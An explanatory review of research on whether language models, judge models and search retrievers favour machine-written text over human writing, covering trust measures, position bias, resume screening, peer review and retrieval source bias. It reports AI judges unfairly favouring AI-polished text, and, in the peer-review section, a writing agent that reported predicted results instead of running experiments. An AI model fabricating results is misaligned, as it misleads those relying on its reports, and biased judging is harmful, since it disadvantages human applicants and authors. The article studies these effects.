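# How much language models trust text written by other models compared with human-written text

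## What does it mean for a language model to trust a text?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word of a passage. By predicting one word after another, it can write, summarise and answer questions. With access to other software, it can also send messages, fill in forms and place orders. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models.

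Much of what these models now read was written by a language model. Job applicants draft resumes with one, and employers screen them with the same model or another. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) describes the same pattern in content moderation, academic peer review, education and customer service. Shopping agents, programs that browse and buy for a customer, read product pages that a model may have written. Some online shops accept these agents, while others, including Amazon, block them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). Search systems built on language models rank pages written by other models, and agents that work in teams send each other messages that people may never read.

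A language model may give text written by other models more or less credit than human writing of the same quality, and it may give its own text even more credit. This credit is usually called trust, but researchers use the word for at least four different things.

### Four senses of trust

Suppose a shopping agent reads a machine-written advertisement for headphones that claims forty hours of battery life and advises buyers to add the hard case. The agent might choose these headphones over a similar pair with a human-written advertisement, which is a preference for the text. It might tell its user that the battery lasts forty hours, which is acceptance of a claim. It might put the case in the basket, which is following advice. If the user asks how reliable the advertiser is, it might answer "very", which is a statement about the author's trustworthiness.

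A model can prefer a text, accept its claims, follow its advice or rate its author as reliable without doing the other three. The agent can prefer a clear, well-ordered advertisement but still tell a user who asks that the battery life is closer to thirty hours. It can accept the advertised forty hours and leave out the case because the user already owns one. It can also add the case while rating the advertiser as unreliable, since a case costs little and checking takes time. Wording and layout can decide which text a model prefers, while whether it accepts a claim depends more on how well the claim fits its training and the other text in its context. Whether it follows advice also depends on how serious a mistake would be. Its rating of an author may reflect little more than what people usually write about authors of that kind.

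Research on people has long distinguished trust from reliance and trustworthiness. *LLM or Human?* (2026) adopts a common definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, and trustworthiness is a quality of the system itself. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) repeats a warning from the same literature that people's dependence on a source is not evidence that the source deserves it. Trust and reliance do differ in practice. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more, apparently because asking a machine is socially easier. Similarly, Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI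 for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions.

Nobody knows whether a language model has attitudes at all, and experimenters can observe only its output. They therefore compare stated trust, which is a model's statements about a source's reliability, with revealed trust, which is how far the model's decisions follow that source.

Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, set up conversations between two copies of the same model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3). They tried several ways of building trust, such as small talk or an instruction that described a long collaboration. They then measured trust with a psychological questionnaire, investment games, and a test of whether one copy could persuade the other to change its first answer. The methods that most increased one measure often had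 little effect on another, and the correlations between kinds of measure ranged from low to strongly negative. Small talk combined with a trusting instruction worked best for persuasion and worst in the investment games. The study covered only three models, all tested in July 2025, but a single "trust score" for any of them would have hidden these differences.

### Three comparisons

Saying that a model trusts AI text implies a comparison, which researchers can set up in three ways. They can compare the model's own text with text by other models. A model that rates its own text above equally good text by others shows self-preference. They can also compare AI-written text with human-written text. A model that picks the AI text more often than the text's quality warrants has a preference for AI text, whichever model wrote it. Finally, they can keep the text the same and change only the authorship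 label, a statement, true or false, about who or what wrote it.

The hiring experiment by Xu and colleagues shows how easily the first two can be confused. They took 2,245 resumes that people had written before generative AI was common and had several models produce their own versions. GPT-4o favoured its own versions over the human originals, with a bias above 80% on the researchers' measure even after they controlled for content quality. That comparison alone would have suggested that GPT-4o favoured its own writing in particular, but it did not consistently favour its own versions over those by other models, which suggests a more general preference for machine-polished resumes. DeepSeek-V3, however, favoured its own versions over both the human originals and those by Llama 3.3 70B.

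Comparisons between different texts are usually blind, meaning that the model sees the texts but is not told who or what wrote them. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used this design for choices between products, scientific papers and films. The model may still pick up the style of machine prose, though the experimenters neither assumed nor tested this. A blind test therefore measures the effect of the words themselves, including any clues they contain about authorship. A label experiment keeps the words the same and changes the stated source, so quality, length and style cannot explain the result, but it cannot show what a model would do when nobody tells it the source.

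In many of these experiments, the model under test acts as a judge model, which scores texts or picks the better of two. The practice took off in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues introduced a test called MT-Bench. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), they found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. Developers now use judge models to rank other models and to supply the rewards that train them, so a judge model's preferences can spread well beyond the test where they first appear.

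### Perplexity

One candidate for such a taste is familiarity, and its usual measure is perplexity: how unexpected a text is to a given model. As it reads, a model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word). For a text of N tokens w₁ to w_N,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

where p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token i given everything before it. Take a text of four tokens to which the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. If the probabilities had been 0.1, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.1, the product would be 1/10,000 and the perplexity 10. On average the model was then as unsure as if it had to guess among ten equally likely tokens at each step.

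Perplexity depends on both the text and the model reading it, so the same paragraph can be predictable to one model and surprising to another. A model writes mostly by picking tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text tends to have low perplexity when it reads it back. Text from another model with similar training may also have low perplexity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that judge models favour low-perplexity text in general. If so, self-preference would be one case of a broader preference for familiar text.

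### Why a preference rate is not yet a bias

If a model picks the AI-written text in 70% of pairs, the AI text may simply have been better. Researchers try to rule this out by holding the content fixed. Laurito and colleagues had GPT-4 reduce each human-written product description to a list of features, then had models write new descriptions from the title and the list. The two descriptions then shared the same facts, but one could still be better written, which can be a fair reason to choose it. So they also asked people to make the same choices blind, and counted as bias only the amount by which the models' preference exceeded the human one. But if a model can detect merits that human readers miss, some of that excess is good judgement rather than bias.

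Length is easier to deal with. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that judge models tend to prefer longer answers even when the extra text is irrelevant or repetitive. It suggests either telling the judge to penalise padding or cutting the answers to a fixed length. When Laurito and colleagues first had models write abstracts for scientific papers, the abstracts were two or three times as long as the human ones. They had to add a word limit to the prompt to make the comparison meaningful.

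Then there is position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of its place in the list. It can manufacture a preference or bury one. In an example from the same study, a model takes whatever comes first on 80% of its choices. On the other 20% it goes by the texts, and takes the AI-written one nine times in ten. If the AI text always comes first, it wins 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 98% of the time. If it always comes second, it wins 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%. The standard remedy is order swapping, which means showing every pair twice, once each way round. The AI text then gets the benefit of first place in half the trials, and its share is

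0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

Swapping the order of the texts removes the advantage a text gets from its position, but it also moves the measured preference towards 50%. The overall figure is 58%, even though the preference is 90% in the choices that depended on the texts.

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that judging a pair in only one order cannot separate a judge's preference from its position bias. Judging it in both orders can, if position shifts the log-odds by the same amount in opposite directions, because the shifts then cancel in the average. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the AI text wins. For 98% and 18% they are 3.89 and −1.52, and their average of 1.19 converts back to 77%. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies a correction of this kind to 21 judge models and more than 410,000 judgments, and notes that the result generally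 differs from the plain average of the two orders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a simpler rule, which counts a pair as a tie when the verdict changes with the order. If the two verdicts are independent, the example model produces ties on about 81% of pairs, and the AI text wins 91% of the rest.

| How the experimenter counts | Share won by the AI text |
|---|---|
| AI text always first | 98% |
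| AI text always second | 18% |
| Both orders, plain average | 58% |
| Both orders, constant push removed from the log-odds | 77% |
| Both orders, only pairs with the same winner twice | 91% |

The last three figures are all defensible, but each rests on a different assumption about how position affects a choice. Readers need to know which assumption was used to calculate a preference rate.

The effect of position depends on the model and the task. In the experiments of Laurito and colleagues, GPT-4 chose the first film summary 73% of the time but the first paper abstract only 47% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that the answer shown first won 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 17 of 29 with GPT-4.1-mini, though the second result is within the range of chance. Across the judge models used by Cai and colleagues, the effect varied in direction as well as size,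 so it does not always favour the first option.

A model can also be sensitive to order without favouring any position. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had 20 judge set-ups decide legal disputes, then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge, but only eight set-ups significantly favoured one position, three the first party and five the second. GPT-5-nano on its minimal reasoning setting changed its verdict most often, in 58% of trials, yet it chose the first party 51% of the time, close to an even split. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict least often, in 11% of trials. That may be little more than random variation between runs, because when the prompt contained no arguments, its repeated runs gave the usual answer only about nine times in ten.

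Position bias is often worst in smaller models. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), reversing the order produced inconsistent verdicts on 76% of pairs with Llama 3 8B, 44% with Qwen3-4B and 25% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The effect nearly disappears when a question has a right answer that the model can find. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the answer options on 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test, and the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed by about a tenth of a percentage point. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when the two candidates are close in quality. This is a problem for fair tests of preference for AI text, which deliberately use pairs of nearly equal quality.

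Even without all these effects, the rate at which a judge picks AI text doesn't show how strong its preference is. Suppose a judge must always name a winner and picks the AI text 60% of the time. It may lean slightly towards AI text on every pair, or it may see no difference on 80% of pairs, split those evenly, and pick the AI text on all the others (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6). Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot distinguish such cases, and that experimenters must allow ties to measure how often the judge had no real preference.

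## Do models choose AI-written text when the author is hidden?

In most blind tests published so far, models prefer AI-written text, and they choose it more often than people do. The size of the preference depends heavily on the kind of text, and part of it may be because the AI-written text is better.

### Products, papers and films

The best-known test appeared in July 2025 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Laurito and colleagues took 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a human-written description. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) each wrote their own description of every item. The same models then read pairs of human and AI descriptions, in both orders, and picked a product to recommend, a paper for a literature review or a film to buy. Thirteen research assistants, six for each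 kind of item, made the same choices, but only for pairs in which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote the AI description.

| AI text by | Item | Models chose the AI-described item | People chose it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 89% | 36% | 53 |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 78% | 61% | 17 |
| GPT-4 | Films | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 66% | 29% | 37 |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 60% | 49% | 11 |
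| GPT-3.5 | Films | 56% | 57% | −1 |

Models preferred GPT-4's product advertisements, but people preferred the human-written ones by nearly two to one. For papers and films, people and models both preferred GPT-4's text. People chose it 61% of the time for papers and 58% for films, compared with 78% and 70% for models. Measured from an even split, people's preference was about two-fifths as strong as the models'. For film summaries written by GPT-3.5, the gap between people and models disappeared.

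The film pairs are also the least well matched. The models worked from a feature list for products and the full text for papers, but for films they had only the title and year and summarized the plot from memory. A model's summary could therefore differ from the human one in content as well as style.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the published figures from the raw counts of 21,828 valid choices. Every figure matched, although the experiment on papers covered 93 papers instead of 100. Single results can be unstable. In three runs of one test, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time, while its unusable answers rose from 22 to 142 out of 500. Position bias was also large. In the median run with the necessary records, the order of the texts alone decided 40% of the items. When the order is swapped, this bias pulls the shares towards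 50%, so the underlying preference is probably stronger than the table suggests.

### Their own text, or any model's?

The first preprint by Laurito and colleagues, from July 2024, had a title saying that models favour "their own" content. The published title says only that they favour text by language models, and the data support the change. Because the same five models wrote and chose, Żatuchin could split each result into parts:

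share(i, j) = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ·[i = j] + error

Here share(i, j) is how often model j chose model i's text over the human text, and μ is the overall level. aᵢ is the appeal of model i's text to every reader, and bⱼ is model j's general tendency to choose AI text. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ is a model's extra preference for its own text.

On products, models chose their own text 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time, a difference of 1.3 points. Across all three experiments, the difference was 1.9 points. Żatuchin then reshuffled which model counted as each text's "own" reader, and 17 of the 120 possible arrangements gave a difference at least as large, so chance could easily explain it. The test would have detected a true difference of 5 points 97% of the time, but it could easily miss one of 2 or 3. All five models chose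 GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and declares this interest. The calculations use public data.

*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) also found that judge models preferred model-written summaries to human ones, even when a smaller model had written them. The preference was stronger when the two summaries had less wording in common.

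### Is the excess a bias?

Laurito and colleagues count as bias only the amount by which models choose AI text more often than humans do. The human rate comes from six readers per experiment, and the authors call it preliminary. The readers could also say they had no preference, while the prompts told the models to pick one. Other readers might have chosen the AI text more often. In *LLM or Human?*, 45% of participants liked AI-edited abstracts best, against 27–28% each for human-written and fully AI-generated ones. Raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) also tended to prefer AI-improved scientific text, mainly for clarity and excitement, though they still preferred the original in a substantial share of cases. With readers like these, the 17-point gap on papers might shrink a good deal, but the 53-point gap on products would be much harder to explain by the choice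 of readers.

Models may also notice merits that people miss. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) concludes that a model referee can tell whether a finance paper is correct and clearly written, but not whether it is important. Preferring clear abstracts is reasonable when the reader wants a clear abstract. In the product test, however, both advertisements describe the same headphones, so a model that treats better prose as evidence of better headphones is making a mistake.

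When two products are identical, a model can only choose between them by their descriptions, so even a faint preference for AI prose can lead it to pick the AI-written description 89% of the time. Laurito and colleagues never paired a better product described by a human with a worse one described by an AI. Their data therefore cannot show how much quality a model would give up for style.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, used ratings instead of a forced choice. People and a judge model rated 100 human stories and 100 stories by five models without being told who wrote them. People scored the two sets nearly alike on most of the eleven qualities. The judge model scored the AI stories higher on all eleven and gave every AI story full marks on six. On novelty, the judge's gap in favour of AI was 0.70 points,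 compared with 0.15 for people. On creativity, the two gaps were almost identical, at 0.10 and 0.11. The judge's creativity gap is statistically significant mainly because its scores varied so little, with nearly every story close to the maximum. The evidence of bias is strong for novelty and fluency but weak for creativity.

The preference also isn't universal. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models choosing blind between human and AI passages in various literary styles picked each almost exactly half the time.

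The five models in the original experiment date from 2023 and 2024, and Żatuchin's analysis adds no newer ones, so it is an open question whether the leading models of late 2026 would choose the same way.

### Resumes

Xu and colleagues tested a choice with higher stakes, using resumes. They removed the short summary at the top of each resume, gave a model the rest, and asked it to write a new summary of 30 to 80 words. A judge model then saw both summaries, in random order and without the rest of the resume, and named the stronger candidate.

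Their measure of bias is the rate at which a judge picks its own summary minus the rate at which it picks the human one, so GPT-4o's raw bias of 98% means that it chose its own summary about 99 times in 100. On the same scale, the 89% selection rate for GPT-4's product descriptions would be a bias of 78%.

To allow for quality, the researchers fitted a regression that included length, tone, grammar and each summary's overlap with the rest of the resume. It also included a term β for summaries that the judge had written itself. The adjusted bias is

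bias = e^β/(1 + e^β) − 1/(1 + e^β)

For GPT-4o, β was 2.305, which gives 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82. Xu and colleagues put the adjusted bias of the major models at 67% to 82% in the latest version of their paper, compared with 68% to 92% in the October 2025 conference version. Smaller models showed much less, with 28% for Mistral 7B, 12% for Llama 3.2 3B and none for Llama 3.2 1B.

The researchers also recruited 18 people to judge 30 pairs each. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries over the human ones, even when the human judges thought the human summary was better.

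Even with these controls, the summaries can differ in content. In one sample from the study, the human-written summary is a request for a customer service job that would suit a friendly and outgoing person. GPT-4o's summary of the same candidate lists a degree, fluency in English and Twi, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. An employer who saw only these two summaries would have good reason to pick GPT-4o's. A measure of overlap with the resume captures some of that difference, but probably not all.

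A second experiment deals with this better by asking the models to polish the existing summary without adding or removing facts. GPT-4o's adjusted bias fell from 82% to 49% and Qwen 2.5 72B's from 78% to 47%. Llama 3.3 70B's fell only from 79% to 69%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 72% to 64%. Extra facts explain part of the original result for some models, but a large preference for polished wording remains.

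GPT-4o seems to favor AI text in general, although the study's title calls this self-preference. In side-by-side comparisons, it preferred DeepSeek-V3's resume summaries to its own by 18 points after adjustment. Applicants who expect GPT-4o to screen their resumes might therefore do better to write them with DeepSeek.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. In each run, a judge model picked four of ten summaries. Humans had written five and the judge model had written the other five, describing the same five candidates. Averaged over three judge models, candidates with AI summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in sales and accounting. The phrase "more likely" may understate the result, because the chart behind these figures plots the AI percentage minus the human one.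 If those percentages are shares of the four places, a 60-point difference means AI summaries took four times as many places as human ones (80% against 20%).

The simulation is a poor guide to the size of the effect in actual hiring. Employers usually see the whole resume and consider it for a particular job, and they rarely receive two versions of the same applicant's resume.

Small models that screen resumes may be more inconsistent than biased. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters score invented resumes one at a time. The researchers then lengthened, rearranged or polished the text, or garbled its layout, without changing the facts. The ranking of two candidates changed in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons. For one model, Qwen2.5 7B, AI polish changed 40% of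 rankings and a garbled layout changed 47%. These figures include changes in either direction, so they show that presentation affects rankings, but not whether AI polish helps a candidate.

### AI reviewers and AI-written papers

Models also read model-written text at scientific conferences. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites an estimate that 21% of reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, were almost entirely AI-generated, although the conference forbids this.

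Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, used DeepSeek models to simulate both the writing and the reviewing of research papers. One agent took keywords from 100 human papers and wrote new papers on the same topics, and another reviewed both sets. The AI paper scored higher in 66% of pairs and the human paper in 26%, whereas human reviewers did not prefer the AI papers. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the reviewing agent, which favored the style of model-written text and gave lower scores to papers that discuss topics such as risk and fairness.

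To save time, the writing agent never ran its experiments and instead reported results it had predicted. Invented results can fit an argument more neatly than real ones usually do. The reviewing agent may have rewarded neat findings that it had no way to check, which would be a serious failing but a simpler explanation than a preference for AI prose.

Results from real reviews are different. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a model had written, and counted texts above 15% as AI-assisted. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, AI-assisted reviews scored human papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher.

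General leniency can also produce this apparent favouritism, because the AI-assisted papers were weaker on average. Human reviewers gave them 4.15, compared with 5.12 for human papers. A reviewer who gave every paper 6.5, regardless of who wrote it, would exceed the human reviewers' average by 2.35 points for AI-assisted papers and 1.38 for human papers, a difference of almost a full point.

Sharma and colleagues found that AI-assisted reviews were more lenient toward weak papers in general. When they compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper, the extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers dropped from 0.38 to 0.10 points and was just short of statistical significance. Among accepted papers, they found no significant preference at any of the three conferences.

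They also had GPT-4o write complete reviews. It gave almost every ICLR paper between 6 and 7, much like the imaginary reviewer. Across all the sampled ICLR papers, it seemed to favour AI-assisted work by 0.63 points more than human reviewers did. Among accepted papers the difference was −0.04, and it was close to zero at the other two conferences.

This is the clearest finding of no preference, with two reservations. One of the regressions still showed about half a point of extra leniency towards AI-assisted papers of middling quality. The comparison within papers didn't confirm this, but it had only about 65 AI-assisted papers in each of the two middle groups and could have missed a modest effect. The AI-assisted papers were also mostly human work with some machine wording. Li and colleagues tested papers written entirely by a model, and a reviewer with no preference for AI-assisted papers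 could still favour those.

### Would people have to pay for a fair reading?

Laurito and colleagues worry that if employers, shops and institutions use AI assistants to sort large numbers of applications and offers, people who write without AI help would lose out. To get a fair reading, these people would have to pay for a good model, a cost the authors call a "gate tax". It would fall hardest on those who lack the money or know-how, but would be unfair even to those who could afford it. In a more speculative scenario, AI agents with exclusive access to the best models trade mostly with one another and gradually push people out of the market.

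Laurito and colleagues describe this as discrimination against humans as a class, and model their design on a Swedish study of hiring. In that study, researchers sent employers identical applications and changed only the applicant's name, so any difference in response had to come from the name. Laurito and colleagues changed the text itself, so their results cannot separate a reaction to AI authorship from a reaction to the wording, though either could exclude people. They also point out that human writing may carry signs of class, race or nationality that AI prose lacks. Part of the apparent bias against humans could then be an older bias against particular groups, and those groups would be harmed most.

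The argument also depends on the people in charge following the assistant's choice. Peer reviewers seem to do this only partly, since Sharma and colleagues found that reviewers who used AI were less lenient than GPT-4o was alone. The argument also depends on the bias surviving competition. The economist Gary Becker argued that under perfect competition, employers who discriminate eventually lose their influence on the market. Laurito and colleagues respond that later economic models, with more realistic frictions, allow discrimination to last.

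The weakest part of the argument is the price of AI help. If models generally prefer AI text, applicants don't need to buy the model the employer uses. GPT-4o preferred summaries by DeepSeek-V3, an open model, which suggests that applicants may not need an expensive model either. But GPT-4's product descriptions did far better than GPT-3.5's (89% against 66%), so the quality of the help can still matter.

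The effect of a preference for AI-written text also depends on how many people write without AI. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham found that the share of working papers at the US National Bureau of Economic Research with at least one apparently AI-written passage rose from almost zero in 2022 to about a quarter. As that share grows, AI help gives each user less of an advantage, because more rivals have it too. People who write without it are still penalized, but there are fewer of them.

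## Do search systems built on language models rank AI-written documents higher?

Many of these systems do rank AI-written documents higher, and this seems to be mostly because of how developers train them for search. The ranking matters because a model that answers questions from the web reads only the few pages its search system returns, however good the others are.

### How a dense retriever works

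Older search systems match words. The usual method, BM25, gives a document a higher score when it contains the words of the query, especially the rare ones. A dense retriever tries to match meanings instead:

1. An encoder, usually a small language model, turns every document into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. The system stores these vectors.
2. When a query arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector of the same length.
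3. The retriever multiplies the query's vector by each document's vector, number by number, and adds up the results. This sum, the inner product, is the document's relevance score.
4. The system returns the documents with the highest scores.

With only two numbers per vector, a document at (0.7, 0.7) scores 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.98 for a query at (0.6, 0.8). A document at (0.9, 0.4) scores 0.86 and ranks lower. Some systems then use a re-ranker, which reads the query together with each of the top documents and reorders them.

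The encoder starts as a general language model such as BERT. Developers then usually train it on queries for which people have marked the relevant passages, most often from MS MARCO, a large collection of web-search questions. Training raises the score of the marked passage (the positive) and lowers the scores of other passages (the negatives).

### Measuring source bias

*Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "source bias". The researchers had Llama 2 rewrite every text in two existing search collections, SciFact (5,183 scientific abstracts) and NQ320K (109,739 Wikipedia passages), so that each query had a human and an AI version of the same right answer. The researchers and their colleagues compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version was which. They judged the two versions equally relevant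 in 100% of the SciFact pairs and 98% of the NQ320K pairs, and equally well written in 86% and 90%, respectively.

Each retriever then searched both versions together. Dai and colleagues scored its ranking twice, first counting only the human versions as right answers and then only the AI versions. Their measure was NDCG, which gives more credit to right answers nearer the top. The relative difference is

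Relative Δ = (NDCG_human − NDCG_AI) / (½ × (NDCG_human + NDCG_AI)) × 100%

A negative Relative Δ means the AI versions rank higher, and the scale runs from −200% to +200%. When only the top result counts, NDCG here is the share of queries with a right answer in first place. ANCE, a dense retriever from 2020, put the right human abstract first for 15.3% of SciFact queries and its AI version first for 24.7%. Dividing the gap of −9.4 points by the average of 20% gives a Relative Δ of −47%.

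All four dense retrievers in the study ranked AI versions first more often in both collections, with values from −7% to −52%. BM25, a keyword method, ranked human versions first more often on SciFact (+24%), but showed no difference when ChatGPT did the rewriting. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) also describes keyword methods' preferences as varying. Re-ranking made the bias toward AI text worse. When a re-ranker called monoT5 reordered BM25's top 100 results, the value went from +24% to −67%.

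ANCE's gap shrinks from −47% to −14% when the top five results are counted instead of only the first, probably because both versions of the right answer often make the top five. A model that reads five pages is therefore less exposed to source bias than one that reads only the first. As in the product test, the two texts in each pair have the same content, so a slight preference can decide their order more often than it would on the web.

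### Is low perplexity the cause?

Dai and colleagues found that BERT, on which many dense retrievers are built, assigned lower perplexity to the AI versions. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) developed this into a causal explanation in *Perplexity Trap*. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents at several temperature settings, which control how random its word choices are. Higher temperatures produced less predictable text, and ANCE gave that text lower relevance scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 in all three collections.

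They also ran a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts a document's perplexity from whether a human or a model wrote it, and the second predicts its relevance score from that predicted perplexity. Lower perplexity significantly raised the score in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and collection.

This regression cannot show that perplexity causes the gap in relevance scores between AI and human versions. Its first stage predicts perplexity only from whether a human or an AI wrote the text, so the estimate amounts to the gap in relevance scores divided by the gap in perplexity. The estimate would be the same if retrievers responded to vocabulary or sentence structure instead.

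Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, compared the versions pair by pair. They attached BERT's word-predicting layer to each retriever's encoder to measure how predictable a text was to that retriever. If low perplexity drove the ranking, the more predictable version should usually score higher. It scored higher only about half the time, and in 42% of pairs for Contriever on SciFact. The measure may be rough because the borrowed layer was made for BERT, not the retrievers, but the results do not support the perplexity explanation.

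### Before and after training for search

All the dense retrievers in the 2023 study had been trained on MS MARCO, so the study could not separate the effect of that training from the effect of the underlying language model. Xion and Nejdl therefore tested four retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO. The table gives Relative Δ for first place, in percent.

| Retriever | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before | NQ320K, after |
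|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| AugTriever (TQGen+) | −11.3 | −75.9 | −95.6 | +7.4 |
| AugTriever (All) | +8.4 | −71.4 | −91.3 | −5.3 |

Before this training, the retrievers had no common preference. E5, for example, strongly favoured AI text on SciFact but human text on NQ320K. After training, seven of the eight results favoured AI text, though three of the eight had moved towards human text because they started with an even stronger preference for AI text.

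Some of the large values are based on very few queries. The −75.9% for AugTriever (TQGen+) compares two rates of ranking a right answer first, 3.0% and 6.7% of 300 queries, or about 9 and 20 queries. Before training, this retriever ranked a right answer first for 46% of queries, so the training also made it much less accurate.

After training on NQ320K's human-written passages, all four retrievers favoured human text in that collection, Contriever by 96%. When trained instead on the AI versions of the same passages, Contriever favoured AI text by 50%. Training on SciFact's human abstracts gave mixed results. Xion and Nejdl warn of a feedback loop in which retrievers learn from a web full of AI text and then rank such text higher.

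### How relevance labels can favour AI text

In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, with 13 retrievers and 14 collections. They subtracted the AI share of the top five results from the human share, giving more weight to higher-ranked results, so a score of −1 means all AI text and +1 means all human text. Five retrievers from 2020 to 2023 that were trained on relevance labels each favoured AI text on all 14 collections.

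General-purpose embedding models, which produce vectors for search and many other tasks, gave mixed results. GTE tended to rank AI text higher in 13 of 14 collections, while BCE tended to rank human text higher in 12. Three retrievers without relevance training also gave mixed results, but after Huang and colleagues trained them on MS MARCO, they tended to rank AI text higher in 38 of 42 results.

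The AI versions were usually shorter than the originals, and dense retrievers can favour short passages, so Huang and colleagues had a model write AI versions that were longer than the originals. The five label-trained retrievers still favoured AI text in 64 of 70 combinations, though often only slightly.

One proposed explanation is that retrievers learn this preference from the relevance labels in their training data. The passages people mark as relevant tend to be clear, polished answers, while the negatives come from the rest of the collection, which is messier. In MS MARCO, relevant passages have lower perplexity and slightly more specific vocabulary than the others. AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to treat polish as a sign of relevance will give AI text a higher score.

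The mathematics of training shows how this can happen. In the ideal case, training drives the relevance score of document d for query q towards

s(q, d) = ln [p⁺(d | q) / p⁻(d | q)] + C(q)

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of drawing d as a positive and as a negative, and C(q) is the same for every document. If m stands for the document's content and a for its surface features, such as fluency, the score splits into

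s(q, d) = ln [p⁺(m | q) / p⁻(m | q)] + ln [p⁺(a | q, m) / p⁻(a | q, m)] + C(q)

The second term is zero only if the surface features are equally common among positives and negatives with the same content. Suppose that, among documents with the same content, 60% of positives are polished but only 40% of negatives are. Polish then adds ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 to a document's score, and a lack of polish subtracts 0.41.

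The vectors fit this account. The vector of a human text tends to differ from that of its AI version in a consistent direction, which partly matches the shift from negatives to positives. Perplexity alone explains very little, since its correlation with the relevance score was only −0.02 to −0.03 across 57.6 million query-document pairs.

The best evidence comes from an experiment that changed only the negatives used in training. Huang and colleagues first trained BERT-based retrievers in the standard way, which includes "hard" negatives, passages that resemble a right answer but aren't labeled as one. The average preference was −0.097. The preference shrank to −0.023 when every negative was a passage that people had marked as relevant to some other query. The result was the same when they picked hard negatives from among those passages, so the difficulty of the negatives does not explain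 the change.

Huang and colleagues tested a retriever trained only on Natural Questions, the source of NQ320K, and it favoured AI text in all 14 collections, but Xion and Nejdl's training on NQ320K had the opposite effect. Xion and Nejdl seem to have used no hard negatives, which would fit the explanation above. But they also tested on the collection they had trained on, so their retrievers may simply have learned its human wording.

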